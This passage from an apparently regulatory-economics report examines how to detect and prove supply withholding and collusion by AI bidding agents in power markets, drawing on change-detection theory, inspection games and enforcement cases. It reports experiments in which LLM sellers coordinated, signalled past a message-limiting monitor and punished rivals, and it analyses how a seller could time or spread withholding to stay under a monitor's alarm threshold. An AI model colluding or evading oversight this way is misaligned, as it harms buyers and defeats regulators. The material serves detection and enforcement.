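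The sellers with messages also earned less on average, apparently because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, though prices changed during the sessions. A successful cartel gives up some sales to earn more on the rest, but these sellers seem to have given up too many. Their messages are evidence that they tried to coordinate, and their low profits suggest that they did it poorly.

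In the last row, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. Prices rose sharply, but each seller now had its own reason to refuse low bids. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure could have kept prices high without collusion.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried a monitor that read the sellers' messages and limited them to five characters once it found strong evidence of collusion. The average trade price fell to 86.24. Some sellers continued with single characters, such as a downward arrow that may have meant lower asking prices. With the monitor still in place, but with the sellers also under pressure from the chief executive, the average price was 96.16. Blocking messages would not stop sellers from signaling through their offers. For example, a seller could lower its asking price by one cent to show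 that it wants to cooperate. The sellers in these sessions ran on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Messages can also suggest coordination where there is none. Tran and Yu let pairs of Qwen3-8B traders send each other a short message every period. Setting aside periods when the asset was worth nothing, the traders proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages. A search for words such as "coordinate" would have flagged many of these. But the traders proposed larger trades much more often than smaller ones, and they ordered far more than the Nash quantity, whereas a cartel would order less. No trader threatened a partner for trading too much, and none responded when Tran and Yu forced a partner to deviate.

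An agent's account of its own reasoning is not sufficient evidence for or against coordination. Tran and Yu reach this conclusion, as do Lee and Park (2026) in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

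## How frequent revision limits detection

An AI seller's behaviour can change for two reasons, which have opposite effects on an investigation. The first is that its inputs change while the program stays the same. A battery program that submits 500 offers a day is mostly reacting to new prices, forecasts and charge levels, and would repeat an offer if it received the same inputs. The second is that the program's policy changes, because it keeps learning from its results, the owner retrains it or replaces the model, or someone edits its instructions.

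When a program revises its offers frequently under a fixed policy, an investigator has more data. Often only one input changes between two successive offers for the same interval, so comparing them shows how the program responds to that input. If a program offers less whenever its rivals' spare capacity shrinks, although its price forecast and charge haven't changed, it is probably responding to its own influence on the price, which a price-taker would ignore. Once the policy changes, earlier pairs of offers no longer show how the program behaves.

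An outside observer can find it hard to tell a change in an agent's policy from a change in its inputs. A language model with fixed weights may keep notes on past rounds and change its offers as the notes grow. An investigator can treat the notes as another input if they are logged, but otherwise the agent will seem to have a new policy. An investigator with a copy of the agent can check by feeding old inputs to the current version and comparing its offers with the logged ones.

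### The shortest possible delay

Even with a fixed policy and a good benchmark, there is a limit to how fast anyone can detect a change. The mathematician Gary Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied rules for raising an alarm when a stream of data changes. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes the difficulty as a trade-off, since a monitor that reacts quickly becomes "trigger-happy" and one that avoids false alarms reacts late. Lorden's bound puts a number on it. If $\gamma$ is the average number of intervals between false alarms, then for large $\gamma$

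$$\text{average delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

Here $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new behaviour from the old. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts making things up, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies $I$ units of evidence on average, and the monitor needs $\ln \gamma$ units before it can raise an alarm. The paper estimates 3.5 units for each token, or fragment of text, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

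Offers usually contain much less evidence than that. If the gaps between benchmark and offer are normally distributed and withholding shifts them by $m$ standard deviations, then $I = m^2/2$, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. For that shift, the evidence in a single gap $z$ is $z - 0.5$, which is what the CUSUM score in the previous section adds at each step, so the score is a running total of evidence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that such evidence is negative on average before a change and positive after it.

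The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. At one false alarm per 938 intervals, it gives a delay of 13.7 intervals for a shift of one standard deviation, but CUSUM needs only about ten. The formula is more reliable for comparing delays at different false-alarm rates. Reducing the false alarms for 100 sellers from 31 a day to one should add $\ln 31 / 0.5$, or about seven five-minute intervals. The threshold change in the previous section added 34 minutes.

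| Lasting gap, in standard deviations | Evidence per interval | Extra delay if false alarms become ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 6.1 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 minutes |

Avoiding false alarms therefore delays detection more when the seller withholds less. Halving the amount withheld quadruples the delay, and using a better statistic would not change this relationship.

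A seller that can guess the benchmark could work out when the monitor's score is at zero and start withholding then to delay detection. Lorden's bound already covers this case, because it measures delay for the worst starting time and the worst earlier data. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), averaging over the earlier data instead leads to the same lower bound when false alarms are very rare. Knowing the score therefore helps the seller little if it withholds for a long time, but helps more in a short episode.

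A regulator may care more about the chance of accusing an honest seller at any point in a year than about the average time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on detection time for this case. With a 5% chance of any false alarm and a 5% chance of reacting too late, a shift of one standard deviation takes at least about 10 intervals to detect if monitoring lasts a week, and about 14 if it lasts a year. Extending monitoring from a week to a year therefore adds only about 20 minutes to the minimum detection time.

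### Episodes that end before the alarm

These bounds assume that the seller keeps withholding until somebody notices, but a program that can revise its offers every five minutes can stop sooner. If it withholds one standard deviation for three intervals, the CUSUM score rises by about 1.5, and the alarm triggers at 5. The score then drops by about 0.5 per interval once the seller resumes normal offers, so the episode usually no longer affects the score after another 15 minutes. If the score starts at zero, such an episode has only about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm.

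*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) considers changes that may end before the monitor can react. For these, it makes more sense to maximise the chance of an alarm within a fixed window than to minimise the average delay. The best rule under the paper's main criterion uses only the most recent observations within that window. For a three-interval episode, a simple version adds up the last three gaps. If one false alarm in 938 such checks is acceptable, this version catches the episode about 9% of the time. That is better than 2%, but it requires knowing roughly how long the episodes last.

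### What pooling recovers

An investigator who doesn't need an immediate answer can add up many episodes. Suppose the gaps are independent, each withheld interval has a gap of $m$ standard deviations, and a share $f$ of the $N$ intervals picked for the test were really withheld. The total gap, measured in standard errors, is then on average

$$f\,m\,\sqrt{N}.$$

The threshold is a strict five standard errors because a regulator testing 100 sellers with 1,000 different rules for picking intervals runs 100,000 tests. At a threshold of three, about 135 of those tests would wrongly flag an honest seller, compared with an expected 0.03 at five.

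If the investigator picks only the right intervals, $f$ is 1 and detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes 25 intervals, so nine three-interval episodes are enough. If the seller withheld supply in only one in ten of the picked intervals, the test needs 2,500 intervals, or 8.7 days of five-minute data. A week contains 2,016 intervals, which would give an average result of 4.5 standard errors, so a policy that changes every week stays just below the threshold on average. A seller whose average result is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of passing. Catching the seller 95% of the time takes about 4,400 intervals, or 15 days.

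The investigator must pick the intervals before looking at the gaps. The 25 largest gaps from a day of honest offers add up to about nine standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence of withholding. It is better to pick intervals using the profit condition, because the other sellers' offers show when withholding would be profitable. A program that withholds at random moments to avoid this test gives up most of the profit.

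The weakest assumption here is that the gaps are independent. If each gap has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 2,500 intervals contain about as much information as 132 independent ones, and the test would need 47,500 intervals, almost half a year. Correlation matters less for short episodes on separate days, because the errors have time to change between episodes. With the same correlation within each episode, the investigator would need 23 episodes instead of nine.

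### When old data mislead

Pooling averages out random errors but not an error that is always in the same direction. In the test that needs 8.7 days, the average gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, or one unit if the benchmark is 100 units and its standard deviation is 10. An honest seller whose battery has lost 1% of its capacity through wear, which the benchmark ignores, would therefore show a gap of five standard errors in the same time. The investigator can reduce this problem by comparing the seller's gaps in intervals when withholding would be profitable with its gaps at other times. This cancels out a constant error, but not one that grows when supply is tight.

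Updating the benchmark from recent offers removes drift but also lets the seller lower the benchmark by gradually offering less. Suppose the monitor resets the benchmark every week to the seller's average offer in the previous week, and the seller offers one unit less each week. No week differs from the last by more than 4.5 standard errors, but after ten weeks the seller is withholding ten units. A benchmark based on fuel prices or the offers of similar units does not fall with the seller's offers in this way.

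Classifiers have a related problem because they learn from cases that have already been proven. In 2011, the Federal Court of Australia decided the Stanwell case, which concerned rebids from February 2008. A program updated weekly would have gone through more than 150 versions in that time. The economic reason to withhold would remain, but details such as the usual number of offers or the spacing of prices might have changed. Screens that measure lost output and its effect on price should therefore stay useful longer than ones that recognise a style of bidding.

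Tests of the agent itself go out of date fastest. To show with 95% confidence that an agent withholds in fewer than 1% of situations, a tester needs about 300 independent trials with no withholding. The result may not hold for the next version. Tran and Yu apparently stopped GPT-5.2 from punishing a rival by changing one sentence of its instructions. With weekly updates, the tester would need over 15,000 trials a year for each agent. That may be feasible in simulation if the owner provides a copy of each version, but not in a live market.

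### Hiding among honest faults

A seller can also withhold so rarely that its record looks like ordinary bad luck. Suppose a plant really breaks down on 5% of evenings and its owner reports false faults on another 5%. If the investigator knows the real breakdown rate, the excess takes about 475 evenings, or 16 months, to reach five standard errors. If the false faults add only two percentage points, it takes eight years. An unusually reliable plant's owner could report just enough false faults to raise its outage rate to the industry average, and no count of outages would identify it.

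The timing of the faults can still reveal that a seller is withholding supply. Suppose a plant reports 20 faults in a year, and ten of them fall in the 10% of hours when the market is tightest. If faults were unrelated to the state of the market, the chance of ten or more would be about seven in a million. However, some connection is expected even when sellers are honest, because plants that run harder break down more often, as Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki found. The plant should therefore be compared with similar plants that were running equally hard but whose owners gained little from a high price.

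### How much profit can stay hidden

The pooling formula also gives a rough limit on what a seller can earn without being caught. If a seller's gap is one standard deviation in each interval in which it withholds, it can withhold in at most $5\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ intervals while keeping its total gap below five standard errors. Making the record four times as long only doubles the number of intervals in which it can withhold undetected.

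Seller A in the worked example earns 1,360 more per interval by withholding 11 units, a gap assumed here to equal one standard deviation. The table shows how much of this extra profit A can make undetected in a year of five-minute intervals, compared with its honest profit of about 126 million.

| How the investigator tests A | Intervals A can withhold | Extra profit | As share of honest profit |
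|---|---|---|---|
| One test of the whole year | 1,621 | 2.2 million | 1.7% |
| One test of the 10% of intervals in which withholding pays | 513 | 0.7 million | 0.6% |
| A new test of all intervals every week | 11,700 | 15.9 million | 12.6% |

If the investigator restarts the test every week, A can hide about seven times as much, because each restart lets a further amount of withholding go undetected. The investigator has to restart when testing whether a particular version withholds, since that test must stop when the version is replaced. But a test of whether the owner's offers fell short over the year can include all versions, provided the benchmark doesn't come from the program's own past behaviour. ACER holds the user of a trading algorithm responsible for what the algorithm does, so the second test is often more useful.

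The limit applies to the quantity withheld, so the profit depends on how steeply withholding raises the price. If withholding 11 units raised the price to 9,000 instead of 70, A would gain over 300 times as much per interval, with no more statistical evidence against it. Ranking alarms by price effect would still put such a case first.

#### Making detection worth fearing

A large enough penalty can deter a seller from under-supplying even if it isn't caught every time. This is the subject of inspection games, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the party being tested knows about the test and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

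Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the basic condition. If a violation gains $G$ when undetected and costs the violator $B$ when detected, obeying the rule is better when the chance of detection $P$ satisfies

$$P > \frac{G}{G + B}.$$

The penalty has to be at least ten times the gain with the 9% chance of catching a three-interval episode, and 49 times the gain with CUSUM's 2% chance. False alarms raise the required penalty because they also punish honest sellers. If a false alarm has probability $\alpha$ and costs the seller $c$, the numerator becomes $G + \alpha c$. Lowering a monitor's threshold can therefore weaken deterrence if false alarms rise faster than detections.

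Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers don't pay. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also finds that in the basic game, inspections and violations both happen some of the time. If sellers and regulators behave like this, cheaper checks would reduce withholding, and a larger gain from withholding would lead to more inspections.

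Munich's ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them before they could check any tickets. A bidding program that can detect when a regulator is monitoring it has the same advantage.

Withholding also differs from fare dodging in that its gain grows over time. Avenhaus models a violation whose profit increases until an inspection uncovers it, with a final inspection that always succeeds. Without earlier inspections, the penalty must exceed the profit from the whole period to deter the violation. One well-timed interim inspection that never misses a violation or raises a false alarm halves the necessary penalty, and one that catches half of all violations reduces it by a third. Few markets have a final inspection that always succeeds, but a yearly audit of complete logs would bring them closer to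 having one.

### Rules that slow revisions or make them costly

A market operator can also change the rules to make fast revision less useful for withholding supply. This has a drawback because most revisions correct errors or reflect new information. The AEMC calls late revisions a necessary part of the market because they let generators adjust to changed conditions and to each other's offers, and often reduce an expected price spike by adding supply.

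#### Deadlines

A deadline for final offers gives rivals time to respond to a withdrawal. The AER told the AEMC in February 2015 that it supported exploring such a deadline, but the AEMC's final rule left generators free to revise at any time. A deadline doesn't stop a seller from withholding before it. It also forces the operator to rely on old information. If 15 of A's units break down after the deadline and A cannot change its offer, the operator will schedule power that A can't supply and have to replace it from reserves.

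Any workable deadline therefore needs an exception for faults, which gives sellers a reason to report false faults. A one-way deadline, after which sellers may add capacity or lower their prices but not withdraw, would keep most of the useful late revisions. It would still hurt battery owners who learn after the deadline that power will be scarce in two hours, because they could no longer save their charge for then. Sellers would probably protect themselves by asking high prices at first and lowering them later, which would make early price forecasts less reliable.

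#### Limits and charges

Capping the number of revisions would shorten the log but would not necessarily make bidders more honest. According to the AEMC, its market received 6 to 8 million rebids a year in the five years before its 2015 decision, when late rebidding was already causing price spikes. A cap that removed nine-tenths of the 73 million rebids in 2025 would only return the number to that range.

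A flat fee per revision falls more heavily on honest sellers that revise often than on sellers that withhold supply. Seller A needs two revisions to withdraw its 11 units and put them back, so a fee of 100 per revision reduces its gain from 1,360 to 1,160. An honest battery program that makes 500 revisions a day would pay 50,000 a day.

It makes more sense to charge for the market effect of a late withdrawal. Suppose that half an hour before delivery, A's offer of 60 units becomes a binding sale at a price of 40. If A then withdraws 15 units, it has to buy replacements at the new price of 70. That costs 1,050 and saves 450 in production costs, so A loses 600 instead of gaining. The rule works like a forward contract, and nobody has to prove why A withdrew. But a seller whose plant really breaks down loses the same 600. If the chance of such a fault is 2%, the expected cost is 12 per interval,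 which sellers would add to their prices or avoid by offering less.

#### Reasons and notice of updates

Requiring reasons for late changes costs much less. The AEMC first planned to make generators report every late rebid to the regulator, then required them only to keep a record, after consultants found that this would be cheaper. The AEMC considered the cost small compared with the harm from late rebidding. For a program that already logs its inputs, the extra cost should be smaller still. An investigator still has to check each reason against the data. If the recorded reason is a new forecast, the forecast should have arrived before the revision and changed in the direction recorded.

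Notice of updates would help when policies change faster than evidence builds up. An investigator who knows the update dates can compare offers before and after each one instead of searching for a change at every interval. With 100 sellers and weekly updates, this requires 5,200 tests a year, and a threshold of three standard errors would produce only about seven false alarms. If a new version starts withholding in one interval in ten, with a gap of one standard deviation, a comparison against a week of data from the old version would reach the threshold after 5.6 days on average, before the next update. The comparison would miss a seller whose old version withheld just as much.

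The rule would have to define an update broadly enough to include new instructions and new risk settings, or owners would change those instead of the model. It should let owners make urgent repairs and give notice afterwards, because a faulty program can do more damage in a day than a dishonest one. Owners may also object that update dates reveal something about their strategy, so it would be safer to report them only to the regulator.

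#### Random capacity tests

In a capacity test, the operator orders a unit to produce at full power at short notice. How well these tests deter false outage reports depends on how the operator schedules them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The other side can see each inspection, and an inspection catches a violation only if it is happening at that moment.

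Suppose the operator can test a seller twice in twelve months. The seller gains one unit of profit for each month it withholds supply, but getting caught carries a penalty of ten units and ends the game. Von Stengel's formula gives the seller an expected profit of 0.77 for the year, compared with 12 if there were no tests. If the penalty is only one unit, the expected profit is 2.8. The operator should test in the first month with a probability of only 7%, because an unused test still deters withholding. If the operator commits to its random schedule, the seller doesn't withhold while tests remain, and all of its expected profit comes from the months after the last test.

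The operator can avoid that by not fixing the number of tests. If it runs a test each month with probability slightly above one in eleven, independently of other months, withholding is never profitable, and the operator runs only about 1.1 tests a year on average. The budget is then uncertain, since some years will have three or four tests. Avenhaus adds that inspectors should check more often where violations are more profitable, which here means when supply is tight.

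An operator can expose a false claim that a plant is broken by ordering a test while the supposed fault lasts, but a test can't expose economic withholding, because capacity offered at a very high price really does exist. Testing a fuel-burning plant when supply is tight costs little because buyers need the power anyway. Testing a battery can cost more. If the battery has to sell power at 60 that it could have sold at 90 two hours later, its owner loses 30 on every unit, and the operator should compensate the owner if the test shows no wrongdoing.

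## Turning an alert into a proven case

In the log from the monitoring example, seller A's program cut its offer from 60 units to 45 two minutes before the deadline and gave "technical limit" as the reason. An alert about that cut justifies an inquiry, but a regulator that wants to penalise A needs evidence that meets a particular legal test. It makes sense to start with the evidence that disappears fastest and examine the program itself last, because it is the hardest part to interpret.

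### Records and explanations

The regulator should order A to preserve its records before asking any questions. The next update can erase an AI seller's prompts, notes and model weights, and the plant may overwrite its sensor data. Preserving these records doesn't rule out any explanation, but every later step depends on having them.

The records may have to last for years. CRE, the French energy regulator, spent five and a half years on its inquiry into EDF, which runs the country's nuclear plants. *Décision du CoRDiS N°02-40-18* (2022), by CRE's sanctions committee, describes the steps. In October 2016, CRE asked EDF for six months of orders and trades, its outage notices, and the information behind the outage lengths it had announced. Investigators then sent EDF's trading companies six further requests. They did not ask for phone calls and messages from particular days until the fifth,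 about a year after the events.

The next step is to ask A to explain in writing what failed, when it failed, and how the program learned of it. The answer can rule out simple mistakes by the monitor, such as overlooking planned maintenance. It also commits A to one account that the regulator can check.

The Pelican Point case shows why an early answer is useful. During a heatwave in February 2017, the owner of this gas-fired plant in South Australia declared only enough capacity for one of its two gas turbines. Replying to a compulsory notice in 2018, the company said it could probably have got both turbines running within 12 hours, for a limited number of hours, and had not done so for commercial reasons. At trial it was much more pessimistic about gas supplies and also cited the second turbine's condition. An argument about hourly limits on the gas pipeline first appeared two months before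 the trial.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd (No 3)* (2024), Justice Besanko recalled rejecting these arguments. But he refused to increase the penalty for the company's change of position, since a company is entitled to defend itself.

### Checking a claimed outage

If A claims that a fault limited its plant to 45 units, a meter reading of 58 during the supposed fault would disprove it. A reading of 45 would prove little, because a healthy plant also produces 45 units when its operator sets it to that level. In that case, maintenance records are more useful. A real fault usually leaves records that were not made for the market, such as an alarm, a work order or a technician's hours, and the earliest should date from before the program cut the offer.

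A successful test run is much weaker evidence if it comes a day after the supposed fault, since some faults clear quickly. Even when all the records confirm a fault, the regulator should check how long the repair took, because an owner that profits from a shortage can also leave a real fault unrepaired.

Pelican Point had something close to a test run by chance. The second turbine ran for about 14 to 16 hours on 7 February for maintenance. On 9 February, the day after the events in the case, the market operator ordered the plant to run both turbines, and the second ran alongside the first for four hours. This showed that the turbines could run together, but the judge had to decide what the company should have expected beforehand. He found that once a revised pipeline schedule came out on 3 February, the company should have expected to get enough gas to run both for four hours.

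### Contracts and sales in linked markets

If the evidence doesn't support the claimed fault, the regulator needs to know whether A gained from the higher price. With 50 units sold forward, A would lose money in this market by withholding 15, which would rule out the obvious motive. But A could still gain elsewhere, for example on financial contracts or through another company in the same group, so the regulator has to ask for the whole group's positions.

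Contracts can also prove that a statement was false, as they did against InterGen, a company with gas-fired plants in Britain. Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020) describes a scheme that InterGen's traders used on four days in 2016. In the morning, they told the system operator that one or more plants would produce nothing from noon. The operator then paid at least one plant to keep running at its minimum level so that it would be available for the evening peak. On several occasions, the traders also overstated that minimum, which forced the operator to buy more. In the afternoon, with the payment secured, they announced that the plants would run in the evening after all.

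InterGen had already sold power for those evenings and had not bought enough to cover the sales. Suppose a company has sold 400 megawatts for six o'clock, has bought 100 and says it will generate nothing. It still needs another 300 megawatts. It could in principle deliver too little and pay for the shortfall, so the contracts alone are not quite conclusive. But InterGen reversed its notices in the same way on each of the four days. It also admitted the breach and settled, so no court tested Ofgem's reasoning.

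The contracts did not remove InterGen's incentive, because it profited from the operator's payments, much as the Italian plants did in the balancing market. It paid back £12.8 million and received a penalty of £35 million, which Ofgem cut to £24.5 million for settling early. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, a penalty of £24.5 million on top of repayment deters such a scheme only if the chance of detection exceeds

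$$\frac{12.8}{12.8 + 24.5} \approx 34\%.$$

The inquiry into InterGen began after another market participant raised the alarm, according to Current News' *Ofgem fines InterGen £37m for market manipulation in strong message*.

### Examining the agent

By this point, the regulator may know that A's plant was working properly and that A gained from the shortage. It can then examine the program to find out whether the expected gain caused the cut in supply.

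| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and training reward | If training treated prices as fixed, the program did not learn its own price effect there | It may have learned it later from live results |
| Instructions and risk settings | If they explain the cut, for example by requiring a reserve, the program need not have aimed at the price | Whether someone chose the setting for its effect on prices |
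| Version history | If the cuts began before version 4.2, that update did not start them | Why an earlier version behaved the same way |
| Input logs | If the fault signal arrived after the cut, it did not cause it | Whether another input did |
| A rerun with a different forward position | If the offer stays the same, the program was not responding to its contracts | Whether it ignores contracts altogether |

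An instruction to raise prices would be strong evidence of purpose, but the lack of one means little, since a program given only a profit objective can learn to withhold supply. If the regulator also suspects coordination, it needs to run the tests of how agents react to each other.

Input logs would also have helped in the French case. On 17 October 2016 at 11:58, EDF told the nuclear safety authority that it would shut down five reactors for checks. EDF's trading arm bought power for EDF at 16:49 and 16:50, and the news came out the next day. The sanctions committee fined EDF but cleared the trading arm of insider trading over these purchases, for lack of sufficient evidence that the arm knew about the shutdowns when it bought. With a complete input log, an investigator could check whether a program had received such information, though not what its owner knew.

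### What each legal test requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) amended REMIT's definition of market manipulation to expressly cover modifying or withdrawing an order and "any other behaviour" relating to wholesale energy products. This makes the definition easier to apply to late revisions. The amendment does not apply in Great Britain, which had left the EU.

US law depends more on the seller's state of mind. FERC's 2006 anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud, which FERC interprets broadly to include conduct meant to obstruct a well-functioning market. A separate rule requires sellers to give market operators accurate information.

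| Legal test | False statement | Effect on price | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMIT: misleading signals | Not necessary; an order can give the signal | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| REMIT: artificial price | Not necessary | Actual or likely | Not necessary |
| REMIT: spreading false information | Necessary | Not necessary | The seller knew, or ought to have known |
| FERC: manipulation | Not always, but some form of fraud | Not necessary | Intentional or reckless conduct |
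| FERC: accurate information | A false or misleading statement or omission | Not necessary | Not necessary, but due diligence is a defence |
| Australia: short-term capacity information | An inaccurate estimate | Not necessary | Not necessary |

The artificial-price test best fits cases where A withholds supply without making a false statement. Once the regulator shows that A secured an artificial price, A can escape liability only by showing that its reasons were legitimate and that it followed accepted market practice. But the regulator must first show that the price of 70 was artificial, which requires an uncertain competitive benchmark. ACER's guidance on withholding can help investigators apply the test, but it does not bind the courts.

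#### What regulators actually proved

None of the following cases depended on an estimate of what a price-taker would have offered.

| Company | Main proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| InterGen | False statements, which its contracts contradicted | £12.8 million repaid, £24.5 million penalty |
| EDF | Failure to disclose expected reactor shutdowns, and purchases made with that knowledge | €500,000 fine |
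| EDF Trading | Duplicate purchase orders and their undisputed effect on prices | €50,000 fine |
| Pelican Point Power | An inaccurate estimate of available capacity | A$900,000 penalty |

EDF's reactors did need checks, so its offence was failing to disclose them rather than withholding power. ACER's *French energy regulator (CRE) fines EDF with the first sanction* (2022) describes the fine as the first penalty for insider trading under REMIT. In a later French case about outage information, CRE fined the energy company Engie €500,000, partly for 22 failures to publish (CRE, 2024). France's highest administrative court upheld that decision in principle in June 2025 (CRE, *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie salue la décision du Conseil d’Etat*, 2025).

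The Pelican Point case is even further from proven withholding. The company declared 220 megawatts when it should have declared 320, and Justice Besanko found that it had misunderstood the rules. The error brought it no commercial gain and did not cause the power cuts in South Australia that day. The judge chose a penalty between the A$3 million that the regulator wanted and the A$500,000 that the company proposed. The company also agreed to pay A$950,000 in costs, according to the Australian Energy Regulator.

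These cases suggest that a regulator should first look for a statement it can disprove. This approach would miss a seller that truthfully declares all its capacity but asks a very high price for part of it.

### When no person chose the offer

Of these cases, EDF Trading is the most similar to one involving a faulty AI seller. In November 2016, the company accidentally submitted purchase orders twice, and the price for one evening hour exceeded 800 euros per megawatt-hour on two consecutive days. It was still a net seller in most hours of those days, so the extra purchases affected the market much as offering less would have. EDF reported the mistake itself, but the sanctions committee still found market manipulation because the orders were likely to give a misleading picture of supply and demand, and that test does not require intent.

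The same reasoning could make an owner liable when its program withholds supply by mistake. But the fine was only €50,000, when the legal maximum was €121 million. A regulator that wants a penalty large enough to deter others will probably still need evidence that someone knew about the withholding or profited from it.

Under FERC's manipulation rule, an owner's liability depends partly on what it knew. A case is hard to prove against an owner that had no reason to suspect its program, but an owner that read a test report showing withholding and left the program running could be reckless. The regulator should therefore collect warnings, test results and internal messages along with the program's records. An owner should not be able to protect itself by refusing to test.

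The revised REMIT partly deals with this through duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Its definition of algorithmic trading covers programs that set the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Under the new Article 5a, companies using such programs need effective risk controls, including trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders (Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024)). The power exchange Nord Pool's *Market surveillance newsletter December 2024* (2024) adds that companies must test and monitor their systems, notify the authorities and keep documentation, and that ACER applies these requirements to programs from outside vendors too. A regulator that cannot prove manipulation may still be able to show that the company had no suitable limits or never tested the program.

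Competition law applies when sellers collude or a dominant seller abuses its position. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee under the company's control, so a company cannot avoid liability for collusion by blaming its software. But this comparison does not settle whether two programs that learn to restrain supply without any contact have formed an agreement.

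Enforcers can target shared data more easily. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using rivals' confidential data to set current rents and allow such data in training only once it is at least a year old. Similar limits could apply to a company that supplies bidding programs to several power sellers, but they would not stop a single large seller from withholding supply.

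### Remedies that do not need proof of intent

A regulator can also reduce the profit from withholding without accusing anyone. The main remedies work differently in the four-seller example. Without any remedy, A earns 1,200 by offering honestly and 2,560 by withholding 11 units. The table assumes whole-number asking prices.

| Remedy | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| A must offer all available capacity | A asks 69 for its dearer units and earns 2,550 |
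| The same duty, plus a limit of 36 on A's dearer units | The price returns to 40 and A earns 1,200 |
| The same duty, plus a limit of 60 on every seller | The price is 60 and A earns 2,100 |
| A must sell 47 units forward | Withholding no longer pays |
| A must sell its dearer block to one new company | The new owner gains 460 by withholding 11 units |

#### Duties to offer and caps

A duty to offer capacity must come with a limit on the asking price, or the seller will switch from physical to economic withholding. A price limit alone isn't enough either, because the seller can keep the units back. The two rules together work well for a plant whose costs the regulator knows, but the regulator still has to check claimed faults because the seller can report false outages.

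A single cap for the whole market is simpler but cruder. With a cap of 60, D cannot recover its cost of 70 and will stop offering. If B's plant then breaks down, buyers will not get enough, although D could have supplied them.

Both rules are harder to apply to batteries, whose costs depend on forecasts and whose owners can withhold by storing less. Requiring owners to sell all stored energy immediately would also leave none for the evening peak.

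#### Forward contracts

Compulsory forward sales avoid most disputes about cost because they change the seller's incentive. A has to sell 47 units forward, or 78% of its capacity, before both ways of withholding become unprofitable. Requiring much more than that would give A a reason to push the price down. Even with forward sales, A may still want high prices when it negotiates its next contracts.

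When the seller is an AI program, its objective must also include the contracts. If the owner trains the program only on revenue from the market, it will keep withholding even though this now loses the company money. The owner would have good reason to correct this, but a regulator should not assume that the behaviour will change on the day the contract begins.

#### Divestment

Selling the more expensive block to one buyer reduces the largest gain from withholding, but the price still jumps from 40 to 70 when C runs out of capacity. If three companies each buy ten units of the block, none of them can raise the price by withholding only those units, because C has ten units to spare. A, B and C could still each profit by withholding 11 of their other units. New capacity with a cost between 40 and 70 would help more in this market than dividing the existing plants again.

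Divestment is also slow and hard to reverse, so it is a better remedy for lasting market power than for a program's behaviour in a few intervals. The European Commission used it in Germany in 2008, after expressing concern that the power company E.ON had withheld available capacity to raise prices. E.ON committed to selling about 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and the Commission closed the case without finding that the company had broken the law.
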